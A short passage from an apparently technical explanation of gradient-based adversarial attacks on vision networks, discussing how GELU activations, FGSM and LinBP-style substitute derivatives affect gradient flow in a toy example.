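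Changing the activation derivative may also help less in such networks. Vision transformers usually use GELU, a smooth function similar to SiLU. Its true derivative is 0.5 at zero and still about 0.38 at −0.15. If both ReLUs in version B were GELUs, the ordinary gradient at (0, 0) would be about (2.2, 1.2), and plain FGSM would reach the adversarial example at (0.5, 0.5). Units far below zero would still pass on almost no gradient, so a substitute derivative that lets more gradient through them could help, but it would run the same risk as LinBP when such a unit can never switch on.
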